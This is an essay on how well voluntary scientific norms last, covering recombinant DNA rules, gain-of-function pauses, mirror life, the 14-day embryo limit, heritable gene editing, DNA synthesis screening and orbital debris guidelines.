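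Researchers did not always comply. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied a rat insulin gene using a plasmid, or loop of bacterial DNA, that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. NIH certified the original one a few months later, so this was a breach of procedure more than a danger to the public. In a more serious case in 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding.

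The Guidelines did not apply to companies, but most chose to comply, according to Johnson. They had reason to fear stricter rules, since members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. The proposals included licences and a total ban until a risk assessment was complete. None of the bills reached a floor vote, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. Fredrickson also credited Joseph Califano, the health secretary, with pressing regulators to use their existing powers over private laboratories.

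### Weapons, ethics and the public

Critics of Asilomar have long complained that the organisers treated recombinant DNA as a laboratory safety problem and left out deliberate misuse, ethics and the public. The summary statement supports the complaints about misuse and ethics, since it covers accidental spread in detail but does not discuss weapons or whether anyone should alter human genes. The question of altering human genes later arose alongside limits on embryo research.

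In June 1982 the advisory committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to make weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. Defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union, a party to that treaty, was secretly engineering microbes for weapons at the time. The committee was wrong to rely on the treaty, but a clause in an American grant policy would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme.

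The complaint that the public was excluded is fair for the Asilomar conference but less so for the NIH process that followed. Sixteen journalists and several lawyers attended the conference, but scientists made the decisions, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. When the advisory committee finished its draft guidelines that December, NIH director Donald Fredrickson dismayed its members by asking for a public hearing. By the end of 1978, NIH had held several hearings, answered 170 letters on the revision of the guidelines and added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

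Public involvement also slowed efforts to relax rules that had turned out to be too strict. Involving the public earlier might have avoided some of this delay, since Fredrickson found that most critics at the December 1977 hearing objected more to the process than to the containment levels.

### Did the rules last because NIH kept loosening them?

The Guidelines lasted partly because NIH loosened them whenever they hampered research. Researchers resented having to ask NIH before changing a project, and the revisions removed much of that burden. If NIH had kept the 1976 rules for *E. coli* K-12, more scientists would probably have ignored them or moved to companies the rules did not cover.

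The rules were most burdensome between 1976 and 1979, when NIH did not loosen them and most researchers still complied. Evidence also supported the later changes. Infection specialists reviewed K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, at a workshop in June 1977. In a separate NIH experiment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. They reported in 1979 that the cloned viral DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

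The committee was willing to relax the requirements for experiments that looked safe, but not to give up enforcement. In April 1981 two members, David Baltimore (a signatory of the 1974 letter) and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of debate, the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

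NIH's current revision would tighten some rules and loosen others. NIH began the revision in September 2025 and published a draft on 19 August 2026 in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The existing Guidelines cover research that uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would instead cover biomedical laboratory research with hazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins, whatever the technique. Institutions would have to post their incident reports online, but single members of a local committee could approve some low-risk work, and the rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants (NIH 2026, table of changes). Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH planned to publish the final policy in the fall. It would take effect six months later, so the existing Guidelines still apply for now.

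### The 2012 pause on bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. After an outcry, they and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work in January 2012. They extended the pause and ended it in January 2013, though researchers who relied on US funding had to wait for new funding rules.

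As in 1974, the field was small and relied heavily on a few public funders, and no participant is known to have broken the pause. But this time the two teams had already finished the most contested experiments, and both published their results during the pause. When the researchers resumed work, they still had not settled how to judge the risk. The US government stopped funding some of this research from October 2014 to December 2017, and suspended funding again in May 2025.

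The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A definition based on outcomes should go out of date more slowly than a list, because it can cover a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The policy does not ban privately funded work, but many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

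### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to restrain an experiment that no one can yet do, the creation of a mirror bacterium. Many molecules of life can take left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might fail against it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

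In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "should not be created" without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* reported that no one had made a reproducing mirror organism and that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be pursuing mirror life in July 2026, though public funders had supported such projects as recently as 2019.

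The call has therefore held for two years, but it hasn't faced a real test. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, and WHO sees few benefits in building one, since chemists can probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without it. Scientists give up less by holding back now than they did in 1974, when they had to put off experiments that they could already do and badly wanted to.

Scientists could have to give up more if they decide to restrict the steps that lead to mirror life. Some want to stop short of a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins inside a cell. Research on mirror drugs and artificial cells, which the 38 scientists did not ask anyone to stop, may bring that step closer. Scientists do not agree on where to draw the line, and one speaker at a 2026 National Academies workshop thought it was too early even to choose measures to reduce the risk.

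The July 2026 US policy classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Within twenty months, the call not to create them was therefore backed by a financial penalty, long before anyone could create one. The penalty applies only to those who want US federal money. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention will require cooperation with rival scientific powers, especially China, because the materials and skills are spread around the world.

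## Human embryos: the 14-day limit and the restraint on heritable editing

The 14-day limit forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. For the rule's first 37 years nobody could do this, because embryos died in the dish long before then. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria are likewise trying to prevent an experiment that is not yet possible. Researchers came close to the 14-day limit in 2016, and five years later the field's main professional society stopped treating longer culture as prohibited.

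Heritable editing means starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA someone has altered. The editing tools already existed when scientists adopted a norm against it in December 2015, so the temptation to break it existed from the start. A Chinese researcher broke it in 2018.

### A compromise at the primitive streak

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. A year later an ethics board advising the US health department cautiously supported research on human embryos, as long as researchers kept none alive beyond 14 days. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

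The 14-day limit is based on the primitive streak, a groove that appears in the embryo at about day 15 and sets the line along which the body will form. Cells then begin to form the three layers that later become the organs. Until the streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a single individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. Under British law, researchers must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

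The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the Warnock committee wanted to allow some research while recognising how controversial it was. The committee did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. Scholars still disagree about how arbitrary the number is. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* stresses that the reports of 1979 and 1984 gave specific reasons for it. But the committees could have chosen a different marker, such as the first nerve cells, which makes the limit easier to move.

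At least a dozen countries, including Britain, Canada and South Korea, have made the 14-day limit law, according to Scientific American. In Britain a researcher who breaks it can go to prison for up to ten years. In the United States it is only a guideline for researchers and the committees that review their work. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which has nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries, included the limit in its voluntary guidelines from 2006.

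### Thirty-seven years out of reach

When the Warnock committee set the limit at 14 days, researchers could keep embryos alive for only five or six days. Progress Educational Trust's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14 day limit* reports that they had reached about seven days by 2002, when the Netherlands passed its own embryo law. Everyone complied with the limit throughout this period, but the norm was untested because no one could keep an embryo alive long enough to break it.

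In May 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both ended their experiments by day 14. The law required this of the Cambridge team but not of the Rockefeller team, which stopped out of respect for the norm. This is the best evidence that the voluntary limit ever restrained anyone, but it is modest, since the embryos grew without womb tissue, did not develop entirely normally and might soon have died anyway.

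Researchers have since grown monkey embryos to about day 27. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no published study that took human embryos past day 14, even in countries that might permit it. Experts disagree about whether it can be done, and researchers cannot settle the question without exceeding the limit. The council thinks growing human embryos past day 14 has probably been possible since 2016, while ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) describes it as not yet technically feasible.

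### From prohibition to case-by-case review

ISSCR kept the prohibition in the new guidelines it issued in the same month as the 2016 experiments. At its next revision, in May 2021, it took longer culture off the list of prohibited activities. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes the 14 months of debate behind the decision. Most of the working group wanted to extend the limit and some members dissented, but all eventually agreed to the change. They feared that a blanket ban would block important research. The timetable also mattered, because ISSCR re-examined its guidelines only every five years and would not do so again until about 2026.

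The society asked science academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions before anyone approved longer experiments. If a country's public broadly supported the research and its laws allowed it, a specialist committee could consider individual proposals and would have to keep the number of embryos to a minimum. ISSCR set no new time limit. Its panel suggested that opinion polls and citizen panels could show public approval, according to Courthouse News, but the guidelines do not define how much support is enough.

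The revision came five years and three weeks after the 2016 experiments. It counts as a formal weakening, even though ISSCR replaced the prohibition with conditions. The limit had lasted 42 years as a voluntary norm since the 1979 report, but for the first 37 no one could have broken it.

The laws have changed more slowly. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a limit of 28 days. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended the same limit in November 2024, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. A 28-day limit would close most of the gap in what researchers can observe, because they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and terminations from about that age. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended 30 days, after a review that included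 a citizens' summit of 110 people. The British limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

### Embryo models and the 2025 rules

The 14-day limit counts days from fertilisation, so it does not fit embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that organise themselves into something resembling part or all of an early embryo. They are made without fertilising an egg, which leaves no starting day for the count. Some also skip the first week of development and begin at a later stage.

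In its 2016 guidelines, ISSCR tried to cover embryo-like structures with a test of "organismal potential", roughly the potential to develop into a whole organism. Reviewers found this hard to define. In 2021 the society switched to a test based on what an embryo model contained. "Integrated" models, which also had the cell types that form the placenta and yolk sac, needed full review. For "non-integrated" models, researchers usually only had to report the work. ISSCR exempted integrated models from the 14-day limit on the grounds that most laws did not treat them as embryos.

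This test quickly became obsolete. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, recalled that ISSCR wrote it when few models had been published, most of them made from mouse cells, and that the science then moved faster than expected. From 2023, several groups made human models that imitated the embryo after implantation. Some developed complex structures but lacked the cells that form the placenta, so they counted as non-integrated and could avoid full review.

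In August 2025 ISSCR dropped the distinction. Every three-dimensional, organised human embryo model now needs specialist review, a scientific reason for using it instead of a simpler model, and a time limit tied to the stage of development under study. The society kept its ban on placing a model in a human or animal womb and added a ban on ectogenesis, which here means growing a model in an artificial system towards the point where it could survive. It made these changes in a targeted update outside its usual five-year cycle and intends to do the same for other fast-moving subjects (ISSCR, 2025).

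| Rule | Capability that overtook it | Revision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR's 14-day limit | May 2016 | May 2021 | 5 years |
| ISSCR's test for embryo models | Mid-2023 | August 2025 | About 2 years |
| Britain's 14-day law | May 2016 | None by December 2026 | Over 10 years so far |

The new wording still has gaps. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, point out that committees usually review one project at a time, so a laboratory could develop placenta-like and womb-like tissues in separate projects that don't need specialist review and reach the committee only when it combines them. They propose that researchers consult the committee as soon as they plan a step meant to make a model more like a whole embryo. They also find it unclear whether the guidelines cover models of a single stage of development, since one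 passage exempts them and another seems to include them.

Broader wording can impede research. Australian law treats some of these models as embryos, and according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics this has effectively halted the research there. British embryo law does not cover the models, and a voluntary code published in 2024 fills part of the gap.

### Was the 14-day revision an update or a retreat?

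Supporters of a longer limit think the change is overdue. The original compromise weighed the benefits of research against respect for the embryo. In 1984 a limit above 14 days would have brought no benefits, but now it might. Errors in the third and fourth weeks of development can cause miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida, and scientists know little about how these errors arise. Norah Fogarty, an embryologist at King's College London, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the public supports research into these conditions and that researchers must study the stages at which they begin. Supporters can also point out that the revision was public and that nobody is known to have crossed the line during the debate.

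Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, responded to the same report with the opposite view. She noted that the limit hardly restricted anyone when it was agreed, and that scientists began asking for an extension once it seemed likely to restrict them. She wondered whether it had ever been a moral constraint or only a signal of what the public would accept. She also objected that the public learns about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain, and that scientists had exaggerated the promise of embryonic stem cells before. The makeup of ISSCR's working group lends her some support. Its members included Ali Brivanlou, who had led the Rockefeller experiment, although ethicists also took part and outside experts reviewed the result.

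NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules as estimates of the danger fell, but embryologists made no comparable discovery that weakened the case for the 14-day limit. They still hold, as they did in 1984, that a 15-day embryo has a primitive streak and can no longer become twins. The main change was that culturing embryos past 14 days became feasible and scientifically valuable, so Smajdor is largely right about what prompted the revision.

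The revision may still have been reasonable, since a compromise between two interests can move when one of them grows, and a limit of 28 or 30 days would still restrict research. The change was less clearly urgent. Researchers had only just gained access to the second week of development, and some members of ISSCR's own working group argued for studying that week properly first. A 2017 Nuffield Council workshop also found little reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer.

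A more specific criticism of ISSCR is that it lifted the prohibition before the public discussion it called for had taken place. The Nuffield Council consulted the public before proposing a limit in days. Where no law sets a limit, researchers who follow ISSCR's guidelines now have to meet a condition that is much harder to check than a count of days.

### Heritable editing and the births of 2018

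An edit to an early embryo can end up in nearly all of a child's cells and pass to later generations. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made such edits cheap and fairly easy. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed to birth.

That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired the organising committee. The committee declared that "it would be irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad consensus in society that the proposed use was appropriate. It accepted laboratory research and wanted the question revisited regularly. But it named nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met, and it had no power to punish anyone.

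In February 2017 a report by the US National Academies loosened the position somewhat. It listed strict conditions under which trials might go ahead, and called for continuing public participation instead of the broad consensus the summit had demanded.

On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, had created the first babies from edited embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos that became twin girls. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for little benefit. Three days later, at a second summit in Hong Kong, He disclosed another pregnancy, and a third child was born in 2019.

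The announcement came just under three years after the Washington statement, but He Jiankui must have transferred the twins' embryos in the first half of 2018, about two and a half years after the statement. Unlike the 14-day limit, this norm could be tested from the day it was adopted, because any well-equipped fertility laboratory with the right skills could have tried to break it. He Jiankui was able to break it because he kept most of the work secret.

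### Did the breach weaken the norm?

Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously. The Hong Kong summit's organisers called his work irresponsible, more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter against it, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, fined him three million yuan and convicted two colleagues. China had no specific offence to charge him with, so it replaced the voluntary norm with a criminal law. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

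Elsewhere, scientists argued over how firm the norm should be. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, the lead author of the 1974 letter, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. Baltimore opposed it because he thought strict rules were unwise while the science was moving so fast. An international commission described in 2020 how a country might safely permit heritable editing, but judged that no one could yet meet its requirements. A third summit in 2023 concluded that heritable editing was unacceptable "at this time".

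ISSCR takes a similar position in its guidelines. It classifies heritable editing as "currently not permitted" but acknowledges that there may be good reasons for it later, for instance when a couple has no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. It puts human reproductive cloning in a stricter category of activities that it prohibits outright.

The breach did not cause such language, which could suggest that the norm is slowly weakening. The 2015 statement was already conditional, and the National Academies had described a route to clinical trials more than a year before the twins were born. The breach made governments and scientists more willing to enforce the norm for now, but did not settle whether it should be permanent. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the norm has not eroded, because other scientists called the breach a violation and did not copy it. Denis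 Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancies, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature.

Commercial interest is a newer source of pressure. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether the technique could be made safe. The norm allows laboratory research of this kind, so the companies' plans do not breach it, but their investors will eventually want a product.

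In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international ban on heritable editing. Their members treat patients with edits that children do not inherit, and another scandal could damage that business, so they have commercial as well as ethical reasons for restraint. The organisations cannot impose the ban on anyone else. In the United States the main legal obstacle is a clause in the federal budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of heritable editing. Congress first passed it in December 2015, the same month as the Washington summit, and has to renew it every year.

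## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening expects companies that make DNA to check each order and the customer behind it, whereas the norms on recombinant DNA and human embryos expect scientists to refrain from certain experiments. Several of these companies agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and most large firms now follow something like it. The main number in the US guidance that supported the procedure went out of date years before officials changed it.

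### How screening works

A customer sends a synthesis company a sequence of nucleotides, the units of DNA, and the company builds and ships the molecule. Some orders are for oligonucleotides, short single strands that laboratories use routinely, and others are for whole genes, which are hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long.

Screening addresses the worry that someone could build a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA without obtaining a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this worry to 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order 78 of the roughly 185,000 letters in the smallpox genome for delivery to a London house. AI companies now set their own thresholds for models that could help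 someone make biological weapons, but anyone following a model's advice would still need physical material.

A company that screens orders first confirms the customer's identity and institution, looks for warning signs such as an odd method of payment, and checks government lists of barred buyers. Software then compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, it compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the software finds a match, a human expert decides whether to fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless microbes share genes with harmful ones.

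### The 2009 protocol and the slow US guidance

Expert review costs money, and companies nearly adopted a cheaper rule. German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to examine matches. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a set list of dangerous sequences. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the plan by September. In November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept review by human experts. Members agreed to screen every order and keep their records for eight years.

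The US health department, HHS, issued its own guidance in October 2010. Officials had chosen guidance over legislation partly because they could update guidance as the science progressed. They promised to review it regularly but set no date for a review, and they didn't begin a concerted one until 2018. That attempt stalled, a second one started in August 2020, and the revised guidance came out in October 2023.

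IGSC revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. From 2017 it also required an annual update of the pathogen database that its members share. The companies used the screening software every day and had a direct interest in fixing it, which probably explains much of the difference.

### How 200 units became the wrong number

HHS's draft guidance of 2009 covered only double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. Some commenters thought this minimum was too short and others called it arbitrary, and HHS agreed that it was arbitrary. The final version asked companies to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but their software only had to catch dangerous stretches of 200 base pairs or more. HHS left out oligonucleotides, which are short strands of DNA, because building a pathogen from them was harder than building it from gene-length pieces. Screening them would also have been much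 harder, since a short sequence is more likely to match something harmless and raise a false alarm.

| US rule | Length to screen | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Stretches of 200 units, double-stranded DNA only | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | 50 units or more, all DNA and RNA | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework | 200 units from April 2025, 50 from October 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
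| November 2026 policy | 50 units or more | Condition of federal research funding, in full force from October 2027 |

The 200-unit threshold made sense while short pieces were hard to join. As assembly became cheaper and more reliable, the threshold no longer separated difficult projects from easy ones. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of assembling genomes from oligonucleotides have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention.

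Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no company receives an order that it could screen. Lowering the screening threshold does not help unless the machine itself checks each sequence before making it.

When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents broadly agreed that the figure should fall to 40 or 50 units. The number was therefore out of date after ten years at most, but it stayed in the guidance for another three. Even then, the government introduced the change in stages. The 2024 framework started again at 200, and a compliance sheet from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told companies to expect changes on 13 October 2026. By that day the framework was awaiting replacement. If the current timetable holds, a funding rule will fully apply the lower number seven years after respondents broadly agreed on it.

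The new length threshold may not last either. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that it still leaves shorter fragments unscreened, and Monrad and colleagues are already working on ways to screen them. This fits Panke and Petersohn's argument about precise norms, since nobody can reinterpret a fixed length when methods for assembling fragments improve.

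### Proteins redesigned with AI

Screening also depends on what counts as dangerous. The 2010 guidance relied on two legal lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. The 2023 version added sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but come from unregulated organisms. Both versions rest on the assumption that a dangerous sequence will resemble one that scientists already know.

In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and several synthesis and screening organisations published a test of this assumption in *Science*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins and ran the resulting sequences through four screening tools, some of which missed many of the redesigned versions. The team then helped develop a software update, and Epstein and colleagues report that the tools missed about 3% of the sequences in a second test after the update. The team ran the experiment on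 computers, so it did not establish whether the missed sequences would have produced working proteins.

Developers closed most of this gap before the study appeared, whereas HHS took thirteen years to revise its guidance. But the update protects only the companies that install it, and design tools keep improving. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening system, expects advances in protein design to gradually undermine such screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

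### Companies outside the agreement

A voluntary screening rule protects only as well as the least careful company a buyer can find. Suppose four in five companies screened, and each caught nine out of ten dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a company at random would still succeed 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), and one who knew which companies did not screen would succeed every time. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are close to these figures. It also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that an attacker cannot tell where an order might get through.

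Companies that screen orders also face competition from those that don't, which can charge less and deliver sooner. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while the experts who review matches remain expensive, so screening takes up a growing share of a careful company's costs. Similarly, a country that regulates alone may put its own companies at a disadvantage.

Evidence on coverage is thin. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies complied voluntarily. IGSC has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but this is the industry's own figure and excludes the many suppliers of oligonucleotides. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that large companies commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. China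 and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined IGSC.

Companies that belong to IGSC can still fill a disguised order. In a test published in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues ordered altered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. Twelve of the companies belonged to IGSC. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly and that the test was misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from people linked to prominent university laboratories. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as a breach of the protocol, but it also means that companies could follow the protocol and still ship the pieces. That is a more serious problem for the rule than carelessness by a few members would be.

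Some experts doubt that screening matters much. They argue that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes laboratory skill that no one can learn from a manual, and that universities already supervise risky research. Others reply that AI is making such skills easier to acquire. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, so the evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

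The United States first tried to make screening compulsory by restricting where federally funded scientists could buy DNA. The 2024 framework, which resulted from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required them to use suppliers that said they complied with it. The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

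Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about whether the framework still applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues treat it as rescinded, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as remaining in place until the revision. Researchers were also confused. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

The new policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main changes:

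- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems, so the government no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances.
- Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.
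- Officials must review the policy at least every four years.

Most of the policy's measures are still to come. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the policy already replaces the 2024 framework but will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance only once it is fully implemented. As of December 2026, the deadlines for buying from approved suppliers have not arrived. NIST's work depends on funding that it may not receive. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

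The policy also doesn't bind privately funded buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. Roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, and Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30–40%. These rough figures suggest that the policy will directly cover about a quarter of the world market. Its reach will probably be wider, because a supplier that builds a screening system for federal customers may find it simpler to screen everyone.

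Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close gaps in screening. The Senate bill would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Large American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can also entrench large companies, since small ones find compliance harder to afford.

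Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that suppliers should verify every customer and have customers update their details every 18 months, but the guidance has no enforcement comparable to the American funding rule. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

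The voluntary norm lasted seventeen years before the United States adopted a policy to replace part of it. It is still the main rule for companies outside that policy, though some older laws also apply to them. American regulations control the genomes of certain dangerous viruses, and export controls cover some sequences sent abroad. A company that ships this DNA to the wrong customer can therefore be prosecuted, even though no law required it to screen the order.

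## Space: debris guidelines and the halt to destructive anti-satellite tests

In 2002 the main space agencies agreed that a satellite in low orbit should come down within 25 years of finishing its work. Like the 200-unit threshold for screening DNA, this single number suited its time but later went out of date, in this case because companies began launching satellites by the thousand. In 2022 the United States adopted a binding five-year limit for the private satellites it licenses. The same year it pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. No state is known to have done so since November 2021.

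### Why dead satellites matter

Objects in low orbit move at more than seven kilometres a second, so even a centimetre-wide fragment can disable a satellite. When two large objects collide, they produce thousands of fragments, each of which can hit something else. Donald Kessler, a NASA scientist, described in 1978 how this could become a chain reaction. The European Space Agency's latest annual debris report, ESA (2026), concludes that collisions would keep adding debris in low orbit even if nobody launched anything again. If current launches and break-ups continue, the agency's simulations put the risk in 200 years at four times the level it considers an acceptable first target.

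Thin air drags objects down from the lowest orbits, but the drag weakens quickly with height. A dead satellite at 500 km usually falls within a few years, and one at 650 km within about 25 years. At 800 km, it can take more than a century.

Most debris has come from explosions, often of leftover fuel or old batteries. Over the past two decades, ESA has counted almost ten accidental break-ups a year. In 2024, break-ups added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments, mostly because of faults in propulsion systems. Bringing a satellite or a used rocket stage down soon after its mission leaves it less time to explode or be hit.

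### A compromise between fuel and risk

NASA proposed the 25-year limit in the 1990s, according to the FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), the order that replaced the limit for American companies. Lowering a satellite's orbit at the end of its mission takes fuel, which adds weight and cost. NASA chose 25 years to limit debris without making operators carry much more fuel.

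The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), whose members include the space agencies of the United States, Russia, China, India and Europe, included the figure in its guidelines. According to UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space, the IADC adopted the guidelines by consensus in October 2002 and presented them to a UN committee the following February. The UN General Assembly endorsed a shorter set in December 2007. Under the UN guidelines, operators should avoid leaving dead objects in low orbit for long, but no number of years is set.

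The 25-year figure therefore spread through the agencies' guidelines and national rules. In the United States, licensing gave it some force. Private satellites use radio, so they need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applied the 25-year benchmark in its decisions for years without writing it into its rules.

The IADC has revised its guidelines four times since 2002. The latest edition, IADC (2025), recommends that satellites spend as short a time as practicable in orbit after their missions and keeps the maximum at 25 years. At least 90% of disposals should succeed, with a goal of 99% or better. A new section covers large constellations, groups of satellites that work as one system. The committee notes that many constellation operators already bring their satellites down within weeks or months, so the voluntary limit is now much longer than careful companies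 take.

### Natural decay and deliberate disposal

A satellite can meet the 25-year limit because its operator brought it down or because its orbit was low enough for it to fall in time anyway. ESA counts these cases separately. The table covers satellites that ended their missions from 2020 to 2024, excluding human spaceflight.

| Satellite mass | Low enough already, no action | Low enough already, but operator acted anyway | Operator moved it to a compliant orbit or steered it into the atmosphere | Missed the limit |
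|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
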